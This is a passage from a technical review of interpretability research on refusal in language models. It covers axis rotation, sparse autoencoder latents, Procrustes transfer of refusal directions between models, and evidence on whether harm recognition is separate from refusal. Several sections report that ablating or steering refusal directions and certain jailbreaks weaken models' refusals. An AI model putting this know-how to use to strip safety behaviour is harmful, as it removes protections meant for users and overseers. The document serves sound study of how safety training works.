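Most studies of refusal take their axes from PCA, SVD or the Gram–Schmidt procedure rather than from the rotation methods above. All three return perpendicular axes, which are convenient because the squared length of an activation in the subspace is then the sum of its squared projections onto the axes, with no part counted twice. But this convenience is no reason to think that the model's own variables are perpendicular.

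PCA orders its axes by variance, which often favours a general factor. When the verbal and numerical factors are uncorrelated, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.98, so all directions in the plane have equal variance and the axes depend on chance differences between samples. If the factors have any positive correlation, the first component in the population weights all six tests equally. An analyst who names the components without rotating them would then find "general ability" whether or not it exists.

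Gram–Schmidt produces different axes depending on the order of the directions. It keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and rescales the remainder. Suppose a harm direction is (1, 0) and a style direction is (0.6, 0.8). Starting with harm gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the second axis is style without the part it shares with harm. Starting with style gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), so the second axis is harm without the part it shares with style. Both pairs span the same plane, but neither contains both of the original directions.

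### The choice of inner product

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors, which defines lengths and angles. The projections in the earlier examples used the Euclidean inner product, which is the usual choice. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) questioned whether it suits language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

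A model calculates the probability of each possible next token y from its final activation h and that token's output vector w_y:

$$P(y) \propto \exp(h \cdot w_y)$$

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every w_y with Aw_y and every h with A^{−⊤}h leaves these products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. But it can change angles. If A maps (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular directions between output vectors end up with a cosine of 0.71. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which angle is right.

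Park and colleagues proposed an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. To estimate it, they assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated. This still leaves as many free parameters as the activation has coordinates. They had no principle for setting these and chose the simplest option:

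$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\, v$$

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the output vectors, which means transforming them to have the same variance in every direction. In LLaMA-2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, apart from those for related concepts such as different verb forms.

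Critics replied that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, repeated tests from follow-up work by the same group. It found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories and random output vectors, which came from no trained model, gave similar results. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a similar pattern in whitened activations from two reasoning models. If the vectors have equal lengths, its figures imply a cosine of about 0.09 between a mathematical concept and its parent category, compared with 0.02 for unrelated concepts.

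Near-perpendicular directions in a whitened space are therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separate. But the unwhitened space is not necessarily the right one to use. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) learned features from a model's output vectors with and without whitening. The two sets of features were completely different, and only those learned with whitening appeared meaningful.

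Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves a subspace's dimension and its overlap with other subspaces. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, angles between subspaces and participation ratios. The difference in means can be computed without an inner product, but PCA requires one to compare variances in different directions.

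The Euclidean inner product isn't completely arbitrary inside the network, though, because models such as Llama and Qwen divide activations by their Euclidean size before each layer processes them. Unlike a rotation, a general linear change alters that size, and the network would need a different architecture to compensate.

Later work derives an inner product from the effect of an activation on the model's output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures how far a small change δ shifts the probabilities of the next token:

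$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_h \,\Vert\, p_{h+\delta}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G_h\, \delta$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The matrix G_h defines the inner product at activation h. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of the actual shift to the predicted shift was 1.000. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to steering in GPT-2 Small. It reduced unintended changes to the output by a median factor of 1.4 to 6.5, depending on which method that assumes Euclidean geometry it was compared with.

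This inner product can change the apparent number of dimensions. The toy model with a refusal cone refused when a + b passed a threshold. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in Euclidean terms, but if the output depends only on a + b, they have identical effects and their cosine under G_h is 1. Joad and colleagues found 11 refusal directions that had large angles between them but nearly the same effect when used for steering, perhaps for a similar reason.

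An output-based inner product has its own drawbacks for studying refusal. G_h differs from prompt to prompt, so the angle between two directions depends on the prompt unless the researcher averages over a chosen set of prompts. The inner product also includes every change in the next token's probabilities, even changes that don't affect whether the model refuses. A direction that only changes the opening of a refusal from "I" to "Sorry" could be very long by this measure.

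## Can sparsity or replication pick out one set of axes?

Interpretability researchers have tried two ways to choose among infinitely many equally good sets of axes: adding an assumption that favours one set, and repeating the study to keep the axes that reappear. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the first approach. They are based on the assumption that each activation contains only a few of the many features a model can represent.

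### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its axes

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its general form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here h is the activation, z holds the values of the latents, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero and lets none fall below zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training minimises

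$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using latents, often the sum of their values. TopK autoencoders don't need the penalty because they keep only the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

The sparsity penalty can fix the axes. Reconstruction error can't do so by itself, for the same reason that fit can't in a factor model. Suppose two latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and most activations lie along one or the other. The activation (1, 0) then has a penalty of 1. If the latents turn by 45 degrees, the same activation has a value of 0.71 on each of them, and its penalty rises to 1.41. Sparsity therefore selects the axes, as simple structure does in factor analysis. But Thurstone wanted zeros in the loadings, while an SAE's penalty favours zeros in the scores,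 like the version of varimax that Rohe and Zeng analysed.

An SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so it isn't a rotation of the original axes. A rotation would keep the number of axes the same and give each activation exactly one list of coordinates. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) represents each activation of 2,048 numbers using 50 of 32,768 latents. At most 2,048 directions can be perpendicular to each other in that space, so many latents must overlap, and many different combinations of them can reproduce the same activation.

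The extra latents can also blur distinctions, because a sparsity penalty can favor a latent that merges two concepts a researcher would like to separate. Suppose (1, 0) stands for harm and (0, 1) for refusal in the model that refused 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. With one latent for each concept, the penalty is 2 for each of the 90 refused harmful prompts and 1 for each of the 20 prompts with only one of the concepts, for a total of 200. Adding a third latent along (0.71, 0.71), for harm and refusal together, lowers the penalty for each refused harmful prompt to 1.41 and the total to 147.

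Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also illustrate a pressure in the opposite direction with an invented word, "sidewalktree". Someone who knows only this word can't describe a tree that stands alone. Their main theorem assumes that some dictionary reproduces every activation exactly with at most K latents, and that all combinations of K latents occur in enough variety. It then shows, under some technical conditions, that no other dictionary of the same size can do this, and that any smaller one must use at least 2K latents for some activations.

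So in theory, sparsity can determine the axes. But the theorem requires features to occur in every combination, and Peng and colleagues note that nothing can separate two features that always occur together. Factor analysis likewise can't separate harmfulness from refusal if the two correlate perfectly.

### Do the same latents come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and called the two shared if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 and their encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, also matched. In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,072 in Llama 3 8B.

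Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with the sum penalty than for TopK ones. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the model's own features.

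Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, and compared the latents' directions but not the encoder weights. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

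The unstable latents lay in a similar subspace from run to run, which Gerasimov and colleagues interpret as the SAE learning different axes for the same subspace. If so, SAEs still have the rotation problem they were meant to solve. However, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot.

SAEs can also reconstruct activations well without finding stable axes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. But in one architecture, only 2% of its latents matched the reference's, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. In another, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Two of the three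 matched pairs that the paper describes have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. Agreement might be lower with different seeds.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theory predicts that small dictionaries contain the most common features and that larger ones contain those plus rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

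They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). So sparsity gives much more reproducible axes than PCA, at least in these models. None of these studies looked specifically at refusal. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, so the theory suggests that an SAE trained on such text could easily miss the features behind them.

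### Latents for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using existing SAEs trained on the base versions. They computed the difference-in-means refusal direction and took the latents in each layer closest to it in direction. From these they kept the ones with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. They estimated the effects from gradients, which avoided a separate experiment for every latent. Suppressing the selected latents reduced refusals.

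To separate harm from refusal, they repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. They labelled the latents that appeared in all seven lists (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) refusal latents, and the rest harm latents. Changing the harm latents lowered the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when random latents were changed. The probability that the reply began with "I", as most refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random latents.

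These results are evidence that latents for particular kinds of request activate latents that all the categories share. Joad and colleagues also found shared and category-specific latents. The results are weaker evidence that the shared latents represent refusal and the category-specific ones represent harm. A latent for harm in general would appear in all seven lists and be labeled refusal, while a latent for refusing only drug-related requests would be labeled harm. All seven categories contained harmful requests that the models usually refused, so this selection method couldn't separate harm from refusal.

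The names also depend on the single dictionary used for each model. Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. If a second dictionary split a refusal latent by topic, the narrower latents would no longer appear in all seven lists, and the rule would label them harm latents instead.

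*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly treats the identities of the latents it finds in Qwen3 1.7B as uncertain, because the SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations. The paper divides the refusal direction into a set of latents related to the wording of refusals, but it tests the causal effect of only one, which promotes the opening word.

### Naming the components of safety training

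*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* gets its axes from the change that safety training produces. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests, then fitted a linear map from each layer's activations before the training to those after it:

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx Wx_{\text{before}} + b$$

If the training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. SVD of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the training altered activations along them. The paper calls the first component in each layer dominant, and in later layers this component predicted refusal well. The smaller components seemed to track how a request was framed.

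To name the components, the paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs, to trace each component's strength back to the words of a prompt. The table shows the results for one handwritten prompt at layer 14. The last column gives each component's relevance to the dominant component at layer 25, averaged over the training examples.

| Component | Most relevant pieces of text | Interpretation | Relevance to the later dominant component |
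|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical story | −0.108 |
| 5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | Role-play | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Demand for a willing reply | 0.086 |

Rotating the axes can change these names. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group of words adds its own vector to the activation. The story words contribute 3 to component 2 only, and "ChatGPT" contributes 2 to component 5 only. If we rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, the story words contribute 2.1 to each new axis and "ChatGPT" contributes 1.4 to each, ignoring sign. The story words now contribute more than "ChatGPT" to both axes, so an analyst would name both "hypothetical story", and no component would be named for role-play.

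SVD does give a reason to prefer the original axes, since they are the ones with the largest changes. But, as with PCA, this fixes them reliably only if the sizes are clearly different. Suppose the squared singular values of two components are 1.0 and 0.9, and sampling error adds an off-diagonal term of 0.05 between them. The angle θ by which the estimated axes turn is then

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{1.0 - 0.9} = 1, \qquad \theta = 22.5^\circ$$

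If the values were 1.0 and 0.5, the same error would rotate the axes by less than 6 degrees. The dominant component is therefore the most likely to keep roughly the same direction in a new sample of prompts. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* describes the eigenvalues as closely concentrated with a long tail, so a small error may be enough to rotate some of the smaller components.

The best evidence for a name comes from ablating component 6, which weakened refusals of disguised requests that combine an imaginary scenario with a demand for a willing reply, but left refusals of other disguised requests mostly intact. The component is therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but nearby axes might have the same effect, as in a refusal cone. Researchers could test this by rotating components 5 and 6 by 45 degrees and ablating each new axis. If component 6 is a separate mechanism, ablating either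 new axis should only partly weaken its effect and should also affect whatever component 5 does.

Even the main axis depends on the method. In the early layers, the components that best predicted refusal were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction found by comparing prompts. The paper suggests that the refusal direction combines several safety features. A direction can combine many components while being nearly perpendicular to each one. If it had a cosine of 0.1 to each of 100 mutually perpendicular components, it would lie entirely within their span. If the cosines were 0.02, only 4% of its squared length would.

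### Congruence and the bed of Procrustes

Psychologists usually check a factor by measuring a second group of people and looking for the same factor again. To compare the two versions, they use the congruence coefficient that Ledyard Tucker introduced in 1951. If a and b are the loadings of the same tests on the two factors, it is

$$c(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \, \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

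This is the cosine between the two lists of loadings. Under a common convention that Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge proposed in 2006, two factors are effectively the same at 0.95 or more and fairly similar from 0.85 to 0.94. The SAE studies count two directions as a match at 0.7 or more, and at 0.7 the directions are still about 45 degrees apart. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of coordinates, but psychologists would not call it the same factor.

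High congruence can mislead when all the loadings are positive. Loadings of (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) rank the tests in opposite orders, yet their congruence is 0.96.

Low congruence can mislead too, because the two analyses may have chosen different axes for the same subspace. The verbal factor from the six-test example has a congruence of only 0.71 with the general factor, although both come from equally good descriptions of the same data. Analysts therefore often rotate one set of loadings, A, towards the other, B, before comparing them. Orthogonal Procrustes rotation chooses the orthogonal matrix T that minimises

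$$\lVert AT - B \rVert^2$$

John Hurley and Raymond Cattell named Procrustes rotation in 1962 after the Greek bandit who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. They warned that the method could make almost any data appear to fit almost any hypothesis. For example, some rotation will always take one direction in activation space exactly onto any other. In a space of 2,000 coordinates, a rotation has about two million free angles. Agreement after a Procrustes rotation is evidence of a real match only if the rotation was fitted to other data and a rotation fitted to deliberately wrong data does much worse.

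Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran such a check between a transformer and a state-space model, which processes text without attention. They fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on the same prompts, then used it to transfer a classifier for harmful prompts. On a difficult category held out from training, the transferred classifier scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the target model's own classifier scored 0.78. In a separate check, they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of prompts, and the transferred classifier scored only 0.33.

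So the rotation needed correctly matched pairs. But the pairs included both harmful and harmless prompts, and a rotation that aligned only the averages of these two classes could transfer much of a harm classifier. Mismatching prompts only within each class would test whether the models share anything more detailed.

### Refusal directions from separate pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared refusal directions between separately trained copies of a model. They started with three one-billion-parameter models trained on the same text, but with different initial weights and the examples in a different order. They ran the same chat and safety training on each model four separate times, changing the order of the examples, which produced 12 models. For each of the 12, they computed the difference-in-means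 direction between harmful and harmless instructions.

At the same layer and token, directions from the same pretraining run had a mean cosine of 0.947, just below the level at which psychologists would call them the same factor. Between different pretraining runs the mean was −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. The runs could still share a refusal mechanism, because each run can end up with its own orientation of the residual stream. Comparing coordinates between runs is therefore like comparing loadings on two unrelated lists of tests.

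Chang and colleagues therefore fitted a Procrustes rotation between pairs of models, using instructions not used to compute the directions. They used the rotation to map one model's refusal direction into another model, ablated it there, and measured how much this weakened refusals of plainly harmful requests. On average, ablating the rotated direction had 0.90 times the effect of ablating the model's own direction, with a range of 0.43 to 1.20. Without the rotation the average was 0.003, and with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts it was 0.04.

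The result partly answers Hurley and Cattell's objection, because Chang and colleagues fitted the rotation on separate prompts and wrong pairs gave almost no match. However, about half of the activations used in the fit came from the chat template's marker tokens. With these tokens included, the rotated direction had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the model's own direction in the four models from one of the pretraining runs. Without them, the cosine fell to between 0.12 and 0.30.

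The high cosines may therefore depend on tokens that are the same in every prompt. Or the cosines may have dropped because each model's own direction came from a template token, so a rotation fitted without those tokens had no examples from the place where the direction was measured. Either way, the agreement doesn't carry over from ordinary words to the template.

The size of the effect is also a poor guide to whether two axes are the same. In three models, rotated directions had 0.90 to 1.20 times the effect of the model's own direction, even though their cosine with any of the model's candidate directions was only about 0.5. In three others, directions with cosines above 0.9 had 0.59 to 0.79 times the effect. Chang and colleagues suggest that the first result may reflect a ceiling, because ablating a model's own direction already removes most refusals. A refusal cone would also allow quite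 different directions to work. They conclude that a rotation can transfer the direction, but say they haven't shown that the transferred direction is the target model's own.

### Which axes have replicated

Among the refusal axes tested so far, only the difference in means comes close to the psychometric standard for replication, and only between models that share a pretraining run. It also avoids the rotation problem, because the researcher decides in advance which prompts count as harmful, and those labels determine a single direction. For the same reason, its stability can't show whether that direction combines several features, or whether "harm" or "refusal" is the better name for it.

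SAEs don't need labels, and a substantial share of their latents reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed or dictionary size. But no published study appears to have checked whether the latents named for harm and refusal reappear. It also appears that no one has tested whether the smaller components of safety training would get the same names in an independent training run, or whether varimax or oblique rotation gives stable axes for refusal.

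Researchers could test whether SAE latents replicate by training several SAEs on the same chat model's activations with different seeds, applying Yeo and colleagues' selection rule to each, and comparing the resulting latents by congruence. The prompts would need to vary harm and refusal separately, or the SAEs might all produce the same latent that merges the two.

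## Is recognising harm separate from deciding to refuse?

A direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both. Because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by examining harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

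### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of exception for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which is one of the marker tokens before the reply. The model has read the full request by both points, but they had noticed that refusals depend partly on the marker tokens, which suggested that the decision might form there.

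Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered. They did this at the end of the request and again at the end of the prompt. They then compared these averages with the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by content, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, so the same requests were closer to the harmless ones that the model answered. The researchers also measured how strongly these groupings correlated, and found requests that a model refused even though their activations were closer to those of harmless requests. For some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training,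 the refusal signal was low while the harm signal stayed high.

Grouping alone doesn't prove that the end of the prompt encodes refusal. A LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, raises the possibility that the model answers some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless by the end of the prompt. In that case, both positions would encode harm, and the later one would hold the model's final classification.

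### The reply inversion task

To test whether recognising harm is separate from deciding to refuse, Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't distinguish them.

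Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that recognises harm should answer affirmatively. They follow the request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table shows the examples they used in a presentation of the results.

| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along harm | After adding the refusal direction |
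|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction produces refusals in ordinary prompts and "Certainly" in this task. A direction that only made refusing words more likely, or only agreeable ones, couldn't produce both effects. The simplest explanation is that adding the direction makes the model treat the request as more harmful.

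The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the answer was already "No". The bomb example is more useful because the answer would have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful.

A LessWrong commenter, jamies, questioned whether answering "No" counts as a refusal, since a model that refuses declines to answer, and "No" is an answer. According to the published reply, "refusal" was mainly a functional description, meaning that the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, and the context determines which words. When jamies asked what would happen if the prompt didn't specify the two possible answers, the predicted result was a mixture of outputs that decline to answer and outputs that say something like "No".

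This doesn't affect the result for the harm direction, but it makes "refusal decision" a doubtful name for the other direction. A direction for negative replies in general would give the same results in the table. One could test this by adding the refusal direction while asking harmless factual questions whose correct answer is yes. If the answers changed to "No", the direction would be less specific to refusal than its name suggests.

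### Tests in other models

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply inversion test in two newer models. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter version of the test, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, steering Llama along the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

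An earlier test had also found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson traced to too small an intervention. That could also explain why no Llama replies changed in the stricter test, but it less easily explains why they moved in the wrong direction.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in six languages. They computed the harm direction where the model reads the request and the refusal direction where it reaches a verdict. The cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. For individual languages, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 in a middle layer.

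Steering along the harm direction made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Steering along random directions of the same length made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests, so recognising harm appears to cause refusal in this model. But steering along the refusal direction produced refusals in at most one in five attempts. That direction may be an effect of refusal on the activations rather than a cause of refusal.

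Kompella and Mahajan argue that the model recognises harm in every language but doesn't always refuse when it does. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages were similar, with a cosine of about 0.90. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about one and a half times as large in English, so weaker recognition in the Indian languages could explain part of the gap in refusals.

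Jailbreaks can also separate the harm and refusal signals. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) projected successful jailbreak prompts onto harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona had high harm projections and low refusal projections, whereas prompts that reworded the request had the reverse. The model answered the reworded requests despite their high refusal projections, so this projection doesn't by itself determine whether the model refuses. That is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of the refusal direction.

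Training can also change one signal without changing the other much. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the internal harm signal remained largely unchanged, which makes it useful for detection. Using this signal in Qwen2, they correctly identified 75% of harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

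Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of OLMo 3 before and after chat training supports the same conclusion. The base model already had a stable direction separating harmful from harmless requests at the token just before the reply, but its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Directions for moral content kept a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier versions, so the low figure isn't due to chat training rearranging all the activations. Chat training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal direction rather than reusing an existing harm direction.

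### What the last token of a request gives away

This all depends on whether the harm direction represents harm. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction from the last token of each request in models from 75 pretraining runs. Which token ended a prompt explained 97 to 99% of the variance in the prompt's projection onto the harm direction in 71 of the runs, but only 3 to 5% in the other four.

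A possible reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The average difference between the two groups therefore also reflects whether an instruction ends in a word or in something else, such as a full stop.

A small example shows how easily this can dominate. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 3 if the request ends in a word and 0 if it ends in punctuation, and that the second is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With the percentages above, the two means are

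$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} = (0.84 \times 3,\ 1) = (2.52,\ 1), \qquad \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (0.19 \times 3,\ 0) = (0.57,\ 0)$$

Their difference is (1.95, 1), so the harm direction is (0.89, 0.46). A harmless request that ends in a word has a projection of 2.67 onto this direction, while a harmful one that ends in punctuation has a projection of only 0.46. If the two groups are the same size, the ending explains about 99% of the variance in the projections, even though the model represents harm perfectly on a separate coordinate.

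Vocabulary can have a similar effect. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory LessWrong post by Maruyama and Pace, computed harm directions at 39 points in OLMo 3's training. Even near the start, before the model could have learned what harm is, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score above 0.9 (0.5 is chance). When the test prompts had the same meaning but different words, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on these reworded prompts were high by the end of training, so the finished model did represent more than vocabulary.

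Differences in how the requests end could explain some of Zhao and colleagues' evidence. Their harm direction is also a difference in means at the last token of the request. If their harmful and harmless requests had different endings too, the exceptions could have grouped with requests that ended the same way, regardless of how the model represented their content. This would fit their finding that, of the tokens tested near the end of the request, only the last one grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model. Endings could also explain the small cosine between the harm and refusal directions, because the refusal direction comes from a marker token that is the same in every prompt.

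The reply inversion result is harder to explain this way, because changing a full stop to a word shouldn't make a model classify baking a cake as harmful. However, the direction in the example above is mostly about endings but still contains some harm, so a strong enough push along it would also add a noticeable amount of harm. The objection therefore weakens the claim that this direction cleanly measures harm more than it weakens the claim that models represent harm separately from refusal. The causal test also has a weakness that the objection doesn't address, since a large push in almost any direction might change a one-word answer.

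A fairly simple experiment could settle both points. Researchers could compute a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests that all end in the same token, and an "ending" direction from harmless requests alone, half ending in a word and half in punctuation. They could then repeat the reply inversion task with both directions and with random ones, all of the same length. Only the harm direction should change "No" to "Certainly". Reblitz-Richardson and Kompella and Mahajan built their harm directions from matched pairs of requests, which should reduce differences in endings.

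Chang and colleagues instead subtracted the average projection for each last token and compared what was left between models from different pretraining runs. In most of the training data sets, the corrected harm projections correlated at 0.74 between runs, about the same as the refusal projections. So the models' harm projections share something besides the effect of the last token, but it could be topic as easily as harm.

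### Why a small cosine is weak evidence

There is no agreed standard for how small the cosine between the harm and refusal directions must be to show that they are separate. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.1 would be unusually large. But when Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as real activations, a few outsized coordinates pushed the 95th percentile of their cosines to 0.90 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5 7B. A cosine of 0.1 is small by that standard, but almost any two directions would also look separate.

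The cosine also depends on how harm and refusal correlate in the prompts. Suppose they are perpendicular features, with one coordinate each, in the model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (1, 0.8), because refusals are more common among the harmful ones. The difference between refused and answered prompts is (0.8, 1). The cosine between these two directions is

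$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 1}{1^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{1.6}{1.64} = 0.98$$

although the features themselves are perpendicular. A large cosine is therefore poor evidence that two features are the same, just as a small one is poor evidence that they are different.

In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found that the cosine between the harm and refusal directions varied widely. It was 0.16 with harm measured at the end of the request and refusal measured later. It was 0.977 with both measured at the end of the request, using overlapping sets of prompts, and 0.49 within the model's written reasoning.

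The angle between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found that the cosine in Llama 3.1 8B peaked around layer 12 and then fell, until the two directions were nearly perpendicular in late layers. They report the same structure in five model families. They also computed a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the text of the model's replies. At layer 27, the two harm directions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harm directions remained nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions.

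That is better evidence than a single cosine, because it shows that each direction reappears in a different part of the text. But Chua and colleagues highlighted a layer where the separation is especially clean, and at layer 12 all four directions were close to a single axis. The way they built the directions for replies also lowers the cosine between them. The harm direction is the average harmful reply minus the average harmless one, and the refusal direction is the average refusal minus the average harmful reply, so the average harmful reply appears in both with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 whatever the replies were about.

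Even the exact angle between the harm and refusal directions wouldn't show how harm and refusal affect each other. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction but still caused refusals, because later layers can turn one signal into another. A separate refusal direction may also add little information about the decision. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared only harmful requests and found that a direction separating refused from answered ones predicted the decision barely better than the harm direction did.

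### What the refusal decision depends on

If a model recognises harm before it decides to refuse, that recognition may be only one of several inputs to the decision. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal also depends on the broader moral content a model needs to judge whether an action is right or wrong.

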